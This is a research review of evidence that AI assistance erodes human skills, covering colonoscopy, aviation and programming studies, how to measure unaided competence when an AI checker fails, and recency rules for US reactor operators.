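Across the 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

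Detection of the most dangerous growths showed no similar fall. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and found cancer in six patients before and eight after, but these numbers are too small to rule out a change. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* suggests that cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small ones.

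If using AI does make doctors worse at working without it, trials may exaggerate its benefits. In the months after the tool arrived, doctors' adenoma detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it, but still 3.1 points below the rate before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials may have overstated the benefit by comparing doctors using AI with unaided doctors whose skills it had already affected. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

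### Other explanations for the fall

The result on days with AI suggests that something besides skill may have changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points. If nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should have risen above 28.4 percent, but it fell to 25.3. Lost skill could explain the drop if the AI only partly made up for it. A change in the patients could too, because the rate would fall with and without AI if fewer of them had adenomas. The drop could also be chance.

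The patients may have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas were more than twice as common in patients of 60 or over as in younger ones. But the later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, and that alone should have raised the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they split age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou thinks some differences between the groups probably remain.

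The workload also increased. The study included 795 colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, in periods of about the same length. Busier doctors may have spent less time inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, but the researchers could not check this because they had no record of withdrawal times.

The patients who had colonoscopies with AI may also have differed from those who had them without it. The date determined whether the tool was on, and Zhou notes that the paper does not make clear whether all patients in the later group without AI were randomly assigned. If staff booked patients with a higher risk of adenomas on days with AI, the detection rate on the other days would fall even if the doctors were just as skilled. There is no evidence that staff did this. The doctors also knew when the AI was off, which may have changed how they behaved.

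The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which UCSF CODEX takes as a sign that top performers are at the greatest risk. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean. A centre with a true rate of 35 percent might reach 40 percent in a lucky quarter, and would then probably fall back. This could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it explains the overall fall less well, since nobody chose the four centres for having had a good quarter.

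Budzyń and colleagues favour effort as the explanation, suggesting that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was on. That experiment did not measure what happens when the AI is off again. A doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the screen may have lost the ability to search, or may only need a reminder.

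The study had no comparison group of centres that did not introduce AI during those months. Those centres would have had the same season and the same suspension of screening, so a similar fall there would have pointed to a cause other than AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends, changes in patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations for the fall.

### The published correspondence

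The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. In one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps might concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this shift becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong.

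Two other correspondents, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, were concerned about sessile serrated lesions, which the study did not count. These flat growths can also become cancerous. They warned that doctors may wait for the AI's markings instead of searching systematically, and that trainees might never develop a good search pattern. In another letter, Kyle Lam also raised the effect on less experienced doctors.

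Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply that the effect might be larger for serrated lesions, because these take more mental effort to detect. They were more cautious about their study than many of the headlines, describing it as a source of hypotheses rather than a definitive result, and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Later studies in Japan and Norway

A larger study in Japan found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from matched patients, half with AI and half without. The study included 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Those who already had detection rates of at least 25 percent kept improving in colonoscopies without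 AI. The others showed no significant change without it.

This is some of the best evidence that people's unaided performance can improve while they work with AI, but it does not establish that the AI caused the improvement. The doctors may have improved through ordinary practice over the three years, and that improvement could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study took place at a single centre and that developers of the AI system were among the researchers.

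The detection rate may also be the wrong measure. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. Since the study did not randomise patients, those with more serious disease may have ended up in the rooms without AI. But if the letter is right, doctors could become worse at finding serious growths while their detection rate stays stable.

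The closest thing to a test of the Polish result is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

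| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they were using it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Six of the 13 doctors did worse than before, five did better and two stayed about the same.

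The result does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3 percent, that corresponds to a final rate of about 23 to 31 percent, so a fall of 5 points is compatible with the data. The less experienced doctors may also have improved anyway during the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

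Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A temporary decline would fit a lapse in effort better than a lasting loss of skill, although doctors could also have regained a lost skill by practising without AI. The studies also used different AI products and different measures of detection, so timing may not explain the different results.

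### Pilots, accountants and skill decay

Research on older kinds of automation covers longer periods than the colonoscopy studies and suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. The researchers varied the amount of automation and graded how well the pilots kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude.

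The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) off. During the arrival phase, their accuracy did not differ significantly with how much automation they used. But their control slipped in places. When they abandoned a landing and flew by hand with the flight director on, they missed 38 percent of their assigned speeds.

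The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as working out where the aircraft was without a map display, deciding which step came next and recognising a failed instrument. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer. When they had to, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. When they flew an arrival by hand with the computer's route still available, they missed 5 of 48, by an average of about 730 feet.

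Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 percent of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Their performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while they used automation. An overseer who actively follows what the system is doing may therefore keep more skill than one who just waits for an alarm.

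The experiment did not test the pilots before they began using automation. All 16 remembered thorough training in the older methods, but nobody knows how well they would have done on the same test then. The comparison between kinds of skill is therefore more convincing than any estimate of how much skill the pilots had lost.

Casner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had largely survived, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

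Skills other than flying also fade without use. In a 1998 meta-analysis of skill decay, Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles. They found almost no loss within a day of training, but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. On a normal curve, that would move an average performer to about the 8th percentile of the original group. People lost less skill on physical tasks than on cognitive ones. These figures describe people who stopped using a skill altogether, so they probably overstate the loss for a radiologist who still looks at every scan. They may be a better guide for tasks that the AI has taken over completely.

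Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants whose firm had automated one of their tasks. According to Lenharo, software had done the work for more than a decade, without using AI. By the time the accountants lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This example is closer to other office work than flying is, but it is a single case, and nobody can say how much skill the accountants lost without an earlier test. Some of the gap may also be never-skilling, since any firm has staff turnover over a decade, and people who joined after the software arrived may never have done the task by hand.

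### Learning to program with an AI assistant

Never-skilling is easier to study than deskilling, because researchers can give people something new to learn and test them the same day. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this at Anthropic. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used the programming language Python at least weekly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant. The engineers completed two programming tasks with Trio and then took a quiz.

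The engineers with AI scored an average of 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it scored 67 percent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to check an AI's work. According to Engineer's Codex, a newsletter, the AI group took a median of about 19.5 minutes on the tasks and the group without it took about 23, but the difference was not statistically significant.

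The engineers without AI ran into more errors while they worked, and The Decoder reports that solving them apparently helped the engineers understand how the library worked. This plausibly explains their better debugging scores, and it implies that an assistant can remove difficulties that people learn from.

Scores also varied with how engineers used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 percent or more, about as well as the average engineer without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Researchers would have to assign ways of using AI at random to find out whether they caused the difference in scores.

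This trial measured how well engineers learned Trio, which none of them knew beforehand, so it can't show whether experienced programmers forget what they already know. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so we don't know whether the gap would close with more practice or widen as people moved on to harder work.

### Evidence that AI can help people learn

There is good reason to expect that AI can sometimes improve unaided performance. When an AI marks a polyp that a doctor would have missed, she sees what such polyps look like and may recognise the next one without help. The improvement among the better endoscopists in Japan fits this idea. So does the detection rate of the less experienced doctors in Norway, which was 4.4 points higher after the AI was removed than at the start. But the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed few colonoscopies in the last phase,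 which raised the group's later average. Once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03, or almost no change.

Suddenly losing access to AI does not always make people's work worse. When Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky used data on 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers there with programmers elsewhere. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones were slightly slower at routine tasks. The less experienced programmers may have been relying on bad suggestions. But ChatGPT was only a few months old, so this is weak evidence about what happens after years of use.

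Whether AI helps or harms a skill may therefore depend on what it leaves the person to do. A doctor using AI during a colonoscopy still has to move the camera, look at each marked spot and decide what it is, and she sees immediately where she and the AI disagree. An engineer who asks for finished code may do no comparable work. This difference could explain why the colonoscopy studies have mixed results and the programming trial does not, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of assistance on the same task.

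### How to tell lost skill from reduced effort

A study that wants to establish skill loss has to measure the same people without AI before they start using it and again afterwards. It also needs a comparison group that does not get the AI, ideally chosen at random, over the same period. The effect of AI on unaided performance is then:

effect = change in the AI group − change in the comparison group

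Suppose four hospitals introduce AI and their unaided detection rate falls from 30 to 24 percent. In four similar hospitals without AI, it falls from 30 to 27 percent over the same months. The estimated effect of AI is then a fall of 3 points, not 6. The other 3 points would be due to something that affected all eight hospitals, such as a change in the patients.

Even that result would not distinguish a change in skill from a change in effort. The researchers could give the doctors an announced test on recorded examinations in which experts have already marked every adenoma, and ask them to try their hardest. They could then keep testing the doctors after removing the AI, and give a randomly chosen half of them practice and feedback.

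| Unaided results after using AI | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Worse in daily work, as good as before on the announced test | Less effort |
| Worse on both, and better only after practice | Lost skill |
| Worse on both, but equally so in the comparison group | Something other than AI |

Recorded examinations test whether a doctor recognises an adenoma but not whether she steers the camera well enough to find it. The researchers should therefore also record withdrawal time and, if possible, eye movements during real colonoscopies. If doctors spend just as long and search just as widely but still miss more, reduced effort is a less likely explanation. An announced test could also hide a real decline in skill, because a doctor might do well by concentrating hard on something that used to come easily.

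Such a study would have to be much larger than the Polish one, which had 1,443 unaided colonoscopies. Researchers would need about 1,700 in each group both before and after, or 6,800 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent when the comparison group's rate stays at 28.4. They would need more to allow for differences between doctors.

Employers' ordinary records won't show whether people are losing skill. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that data on how people use AI describe their tasks and output, not whether they are becoming more able to work alone. Fan proposes linking usage records, with people's consent, to independent tests of their ability, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their work. A benefits office could try this on a small scale by having the AI give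 some new officials the calculated income and others only a hint, then testing both groups without the AI several months later.

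## How can unaided competence be measured, and how much is enough?

An employer that tests its officials without the AI has to decide which cases to use and what score is good enough. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether overseers meet the AI Act's requirements. An auditor can work through a checklist of questions, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training. Alternatively, the auditor can have overseers monitor the system for a set time, recording whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. Only the second method produces a score, and it tests overseers while the AI is running.

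Gan and Gan study the case in which the AI fails. They propose a test and present a mathematical model of organisations whose automated checker sometimes breaks down. Their figures for detection, skill and cost come from the model, not from real organisations, and nobody has yet validated the test as a whole.

### Designing the test

A benefits office could apply the test to officials who look for wrongly calculated payments with the help of an AI checker:

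1. Name the error, such as a payment based on the wrong income. Officials who catch those may still miss forged payslips, which need a separate score.
2. Work out what evidence would remain in an outage. If the checker also fetches tax records, officials would lose both, so the test should withhold both.
3. Collect new adjudicated cases like those an outage would bring. If the checker is likely to fail on an unfamiliar kind of claim, a test on familiar claims will overstate what officials can do. Planted errors can make up the numbers where real ones are rare.
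4. Test the same officials with and without the checker, using different but comparable cases so that they cannot remember the answers.
5. Run the checker alone on the same cases.
6. Count false alarms as well as hits, and record the time taken if decisions have a deadline.

British breast screening already does part of this. According to Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in the PERFORMS scheme, which issues a set of 60 cases twice a year. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, ran a commercial AI on 600 of these cases and compared it with 1,258 readers. The table counts each breast separately, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

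| | Cancers caught | False alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 87.5% | 20.8% | 1.96 |
| AI alone | 88.7% | 12.6% | 2.36 |

The study, which the AI's manufacturer funded, did not test readers using the AI, so it cannot show how much the AI would help them. It does show that scoring needs care, because readers' hit rate fell from 87.5 to 83.2 percent when they had to mark the cancer in the right place. The benefits office should likewise count a hit only if the official identifies the actual error, since someone who rejects a letter for the wrong reason may send it out again with the error still there.

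A test during normal work would be more realistic than a special set of cases, but it is often impractical. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), US guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, notes that a test in the clinic may need too many patients when the disease is rare. It also warns that a laboratory cannot easily reproduce clinical conditions. The office would therefore still need planted errors to see how well officials do in ordinary work.

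### A worked example

In one of Gan and Gan's illustrations, reviewers wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases, with or without the checker. The sensitivity index d' measures how well reviewers tell errors from sound work.

| | Errors caught | d' | d' squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| With the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Target for an outage | 90.0% | 2.926 | 8.56 |

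The organisation catches more than 90 percent of errors with the checker and wants to catch 90 percent without it. It has to use the last column to see how far short its reviewers fall, because d' values must be squared before they can be added.

Suppose two sources of evidence are independent, such as a reviewer's own reading of a file and a checker's risk score. Each separates errors from sound cases by some distance d', but each also contains random variation. Combining the sources adds up the distances and also some of the variation. The best possible combination gives:

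combined d' = √(first d'² + second d'²)

When reviewers are independent, the square of their combined d' is the sum of the squares of their individual d' values. Two reviewers who each have a d' of 1.645 can therefore reach 2.33 together, not the 3.29 that adding their d' values would give.

In the example, the checker contributes 6.25 of the total 8.96, and the reviewers contribute the other 2.71. In the model, people without training in the task catch 12.6 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate, which is a d' of 0.5 and accounts for 0.25 of the reviewers' contribution. That leaves 2.46 for trained skill. The target requires 8.56 − 0.25, or 8.31, from trained skill, which is about 3.4 times as much.

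The unit measures how much evidence a person can extract from a case, so 3.4 times as much does not mean 3.4 times as many hours of training. The organisation would have to work out the hours needed from its own training records.

### How precise is a score?

The usual formula for the uncertainty of d' adds a term for the hit rate, H, and one for the false-alarm rate, F:

standard error² = H(1 − H) ÷ (error cases × h²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (sound cases × f²)

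Here h and f are the heights of the standard normal curve at z(H) and z(F). For the unaided reviewers, 100 error cases and 100 sound cases give a variance of 0.0157 + 0.0447, so the standard error is about 0.25. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, because a reviewer who flags 5 percent of them produces only about five false alarms.

With a standard error of 0.25, the 95 percent confidence interval for d' runs from about 1.16 to 2.13. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, those values correspond to hit rates of about 31 and 69 percent. The test can therefore distinguish reviewers who catch half of the errors from those who would meet the 90 percent target, but not from those who catch 60 percent. One PERFORMS set, with about 32 cancerous breasts and 88 others, would give a standard error of about 0.3 for an average reader.

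Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, checked the formula against exact calculations. It gives good confidence intervals once a test has about 50 to 100 cases of each kind. Miller recommends 100 to 200 when d' is between 2 and 3, and found that the formula can understate the variance by 10 percent even in fairly large tests. Small tests can also be biased. In one simulation, two groups had the same ability, but one judged 20 cases of each kind and the other 80. The group with fewer cases scored significantly higher in 8.8 percent of runs, instead of the 2.5 percent expected by chance. An employer should therefore give everyone the same number of cases, and use that number again in later tests.

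### Estimating how fast skill fades

Repeated tests can show how much trained skill survives from one period to the next. Gan and Gan use this equation, with skill in squares of d':

next skill = survival rate × current skill + skill gained from practice and training

The simplest case is a reviewer who neither practises nor trains between tests. If trained skill falls from 2.46 to 1.51 over three periods, 61 percent of it remains. The cube root of 0.61 is about 0.85, so the reviewer loses about 15 percent of the remaining skill each period, which is the rate in the illustration.

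Most reviewers will have had some practice, so the organisation has to compare many of them statistically, using records of the checking each person did by hand. Job titles and course attendance are poor substitutes for such records. Regression to the mean can also look like lost skill, as it may have done at some of the Polish colonoscopy centres. One solution is to split the first test into two halves, A and B, and score them separately. Leaving practice and training aside:

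survival rate = covariance of later score and B ÷ covariance of A and B

Covariance measures how much two scores rise and fall together across reviewers. Luck in half A is unrelated to luck in half B, so with enough reviewers, it does not bias the result.

Detecting the loss is harder. In the example, one period without practice lowers d' squared by about 0.37, but a test with 100 cases of each kind has a standard error of about 0.8. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that loss, an organisation would need roughly 7,000 cases of each kind in both the before and after tests. After five periods without practice, the loss would be about 1.37, and roughly 400 cases of each kind per test would be enough. Annual tests pooled across a department are therefore more useful than monthly tests of individuals.

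Rates of skill loss measured in other work give a rough idea of what to expect. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results, found that people who stopped using a skill lost half of their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. If people lose the same share every month, the accuracy figure implies a loss of about 10 percent of the remaining gain each month. But the analysis covered skills with a physical component, and people seem to lose mental skills faster. The units also differ, which changes the rate of loss, because when a reviewer's d' halves, its square falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

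According to the meta-analysis, people relearn a skill while researchers are testing them. An employer can limit this by withholding the answers until the test is over.

### When retraining comes too late

If an organisation waits until the checker fails to retrain staff, it still has to make decisions before the training takes effect. For example, it might need a skill level of 1, lose 10 percent of its skill each period, and see no benefit from new training until four periods after the outage begins.

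| Periods since the outage began | Skill, starting at 1 | Skill, starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

An organisation that starts with exactly the required skill falls below it after one period. To stay at or above 1 until the training counts, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372. In general:

starting skill = required skill ÷ survival rate^(periods until training counts − 1)

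At these rates, the skill required to meet the 90 percent target rises from 8.31 to 11.4. Reviewers would have to catch about 96 percent of errors when the outage begins to still catch 90 percent three periods later.

Training already under way reduces the requirement. If trainees are due to add 0.2 two periods into the outage, a starting level of 1.125 is enough. The requirement also falls if checking by hand during the outage keeps people in practice. Gan and Gan suggest estimating the delay from how long trainees usually take to become competent. This is a cautious estimate, because new staff may be useful before they are fully trained.

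### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

The paper's main argument is that improving an AI checker can make it cheaper, on average, to keep less human skill. In the model, managers choose each period how much practice and training to pay for, to minimise the combined cost of undetected errors and maintaining skill. Practice is expensive because staff working by hand are slower than the AI.

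Reviewers' skill makes less difference when the checker is better. The table shows the effect of raising skill by 1 for reviewers whose trained skill is 2.46.

| Checker | Errors caught before | Errors caught after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because of an outage | 50.0% | 61.1% | 11 points |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 93.5% | 2.3 points |
| Most informative | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

Extra skill is still valuable in an outage, but in the illustration outages take up only 20 percent of the time, so managers with the best checker pay for much less extra skill. The next table shows the results after a long period without an outage.

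| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | All | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker catches the most errors while the checker works, but the fewest when it first fails. The recovery in the last two columns may be optimistic, because new training counts from the next period in this part of the model.

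The argument depends on people adding something while the checker works. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) instead models a firm whose AI outperforms its workers whenever it functions, so keeping them involved lowers current output and is worthwhile only because it preserves their skill for later. The paper also separates the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). Improving capability without improving reliability does not reduce how often the firm needs its workers. If workers can change jobs, greater capability even leads the firm to involve them more, because they prefer employers who help them build valuable skills.

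The two models therefore make different predictions about how a better AI affects human skill, and an organisation can partly test which one fits its own case. If reviewers with the checker do no better than the checker alone, the organisation's normal results do not depend on their skill, so Gan and Gan's argument is weak there. A third model, in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), also predicts that AI assistance lowers skill in the long run. But it assumes assistance is a perfect substitute for effort, so the decline follows almost directly from that assumption.

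Experiments do not settle the matter either. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the lumberjack effect, in which more automation makes failures harder to handle, applies to complex workplaces. In *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that Jamieson and Skraaning did not test the effect properly. That dispute is about the degree of automation, not about whether managers cut back on practice when a checker improves. Answering the second question would take years of records from real organisations.

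### Lowest expected cost or a minimum standard

An organisation that cares only about average performance may sensibly keep little human skill. Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the best checker missed 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the worst. During outages, however, the organisation with the best checker missed 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other.

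An organisation can instead set a minimum standard, such as always being able to catch at least half of the errors without the checker. The table gives the cost per period in the model's units, for organisations that all start with the same skill.

| Checker | Lowest expected cost | Extra cost of the minimum standard |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 1.835 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 |
| Most informative | 0.701 | 0.106 |

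The standard adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because organisations that use them already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it raises the total cost by about 15 percent, to 0.807, which is still a third less than the cost with the intermediate checker. On these figures, an organisation should buy the better checker and spend some of the savings on keeping its reviewers competent.

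A minimum standard also avoids the need to estimate how often outages will happen, which few organisations have enough experience to do. Average availability is not enough for this estimate, because a checker that is down 20 percent of the time may have many short outages or a few long ones. In the illustration, if outages come and go at random, the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 whether the checker is working or down. If outages tend to last, it is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once an outage has begun, so managers who minimise expected cost have a reason to put off training until the checker fails.

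Someone still has to choose the standard. Suppose the benefits office would handle 5,000 claims during a month's outage, 50 of them with errors. If it could trace and repair the harm from only five missed errors, it would need to catch the other 45, or 90 percent. The office should not leave the choice of standard entirely to whoever pays for the training. In the model, if an organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30 percent of the harm from its errors, it keeps a trained skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker first fails, it catches 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent.

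### Do the assumptions hold?

The model treats skill as a single quantity. An official may be good at noticing a suspicious income but bad at working out the correct payment, and one score would average the two. Gan and Gan recommend treating distinct skills as separate tasks, each with its own target and rate of loss. Their measure also leaves out things that matter in an outage, such as knowing the current situation and coordinating with colleagues.

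The assumption of independent evidence is easier to check, and some published figures count against it. The review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2022 Korean study by Lee (not the Lee cited earlier), in which five breast specialists and five general radiologists read 200 mammograms with and without AI. The study reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with cancer looks more suspicious than one without. Under the same normal-curve assumptions as before, d' squared is twice the square of z(AUC).

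| | AUC alone | AUC with AI | d' squared alone | d' squared with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast specialists | 0.813 | 0.884 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| General radiologists | 0.684 | 0.833 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| AI | 0.915 | – | 3.8 | – | – |

If the radiologists' evidence had been independent of the AI's, and they had combined the two perfectly, the AI would have added 3.8 to each group. It added only about a third of that, and both groups did worse with the AI than the AI did alone. The radiologists may have noticed mostly the same signs as the AI, or they may not have trusted it enough. We can't tell which from this comparison. The AI added about the same amount for both groups, as the model predicts, but with only ten readers this isn't strong evidence for the model.

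Even where the evidence is independent, a better checker can make extra skill more valuable instead of replacing it. This can happen when the organisation limits false alarms to less than about 2.3 percent and the detection rate is below one half. The organisation can look for this effect in its test results by checking whether the AI adds more to d' squared for its most skilled reviewers.

The model also assumes that people know when the checker has failed, so its calculation of how much skill to hold in reserve covers only the time after someone recognises the failure. But a checker can keep running after the work has changed so much that it misses most errors, and staff may go on trusting it. Testing it regularly on new adjudicated cases from current work would reveal the fall in its d'.

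Finally, errors in the model arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker works. In practice, a faulty software update could disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time, or an attacker could wait for an outage. Errors timed for the start of an outage after a long quiet spell would get past the organisation with the best checker 78.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 8.8 percent. A minimum standard still limits the damage per error, but an attacker can make many attempts. Catching 99 percent of them without the checker, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would require a trained skill of 15.5, which is 6.3 times that of the intermediate organisation.

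### Alternatives to holding skill in reserve

When reviewers cannot reach the required skill, the organisation can change what it asks of them. The quickest change is to accept more false alarms during an outage. If the reviewers in the worked example flag 20 percent of sound cases instead of 5 percent, they catch 78.9 percent of errors instead of 50.0 percent, with no extra skill. For the organisation with the best checker, detection at the start of an outage rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. The skill needed for the 90 percent target falls from 8.31 to 4.26.

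The drawback is extra work. In a batch of 1,000 cases with 20 errors, the reviewers would raise about 212 flags instead of 59, and someone would have to look into all of them while the organisation was already short of its usual help.

A second checker can also fill the gap if it doesn't fail along with the first. The reviewers in the example are 5.85 short of the 90 percent target. To supply that much independent evidence, a backup would need a d' of about 2.42, which by itself would catch about 78 percent of errors at 5 percent false alarms. The backup could therefore be considerably weaker than a checker that had to meet the target alone. A backup that relies on the same tax records as the first checker would not be independent.

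If decisions can wait, a reserve of skilled staff may be unnecessary. The benefits office could continue existing payments and postpone any decision to stop one until the checker is working again. It would need skilled officials only for claims that cannot wait, such as a first payment to a family with no income. If it could bring in experts from another office before those decisions were due, it would need even fewer of its own. An exercise with the checker switched off would show whether the experts arrive in time and whether anyone on duty has the authority to postpone the other decisions.

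## How can operators be kept competent?

An employer that needs skilled people in reserve must give them enough practice and detect when it is no longer enough. Nuclear power and aviation do this partly through recency rules, which allow people to do a job only if they have had a minimum amount of recent practice. US rules for reactor operators and airline pilots are useful models for AI oversight, although both fail to measure important things.

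### Reactor operators

Every operator of a US power reactor holds a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* subpart, operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their licences active. Those who fall short must do the job for 40 hours under a qualified colleague before they resume, including a full tour of the plant and all the required shift handovers. Returning operators learn the plant's current state during the tour and handovers, which they would not do in classroom refresher training.

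Operators also take a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years, and an operating test every year. The standard programme lists what they must practise, on a simulator if necessary. Their yearly practice includes starting up and shutting down the reactor, and responding to coolant leaks and loss of electrical power. Every two years they practise responding to rarer faults, such as the failure of an automatic system that controls the nuclear reaction. If the NRC approves, a plant can replace this list with its own programme, based on an analysis of the job.

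The shift minimum keeps operators familiar with the plant and the job, but an operator could meet it by watching a stable plant for 56 hours. Operators have to build their skill in handling faults through the practice events, and the annual test checks that skill. Senior operators get credit for practice events in which they direct colleagues who work the controls, so they may get little practice with the controls themselves. An employer that copied only the shift minimum would learn even less about whether its staff could work without AI, because they could spend sixty hours a quarter approving an AI system's outputs and do no unaided work.

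Under the NRC's newer rules for advanced reactors, each plant proposes a programme for keeping its operators proficient, including how they regain proficiency after losing it, and the NRC must approve it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program* section sets no number of shifts, which makes the newer rules more flexible about practice than the older ones. Operators take an examination at least every 24 months. Anyone who fails or does not complete it must stop licensed duties until they have finished any necessary retraining and passed another examination. This is stricter than the older rules, under which the NRC "may" require more training before a failed operator returns.

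The older rules may change too. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) listed a planned revision, with a proposal expected in April. The shift minimum was still in force in August 2026, however.

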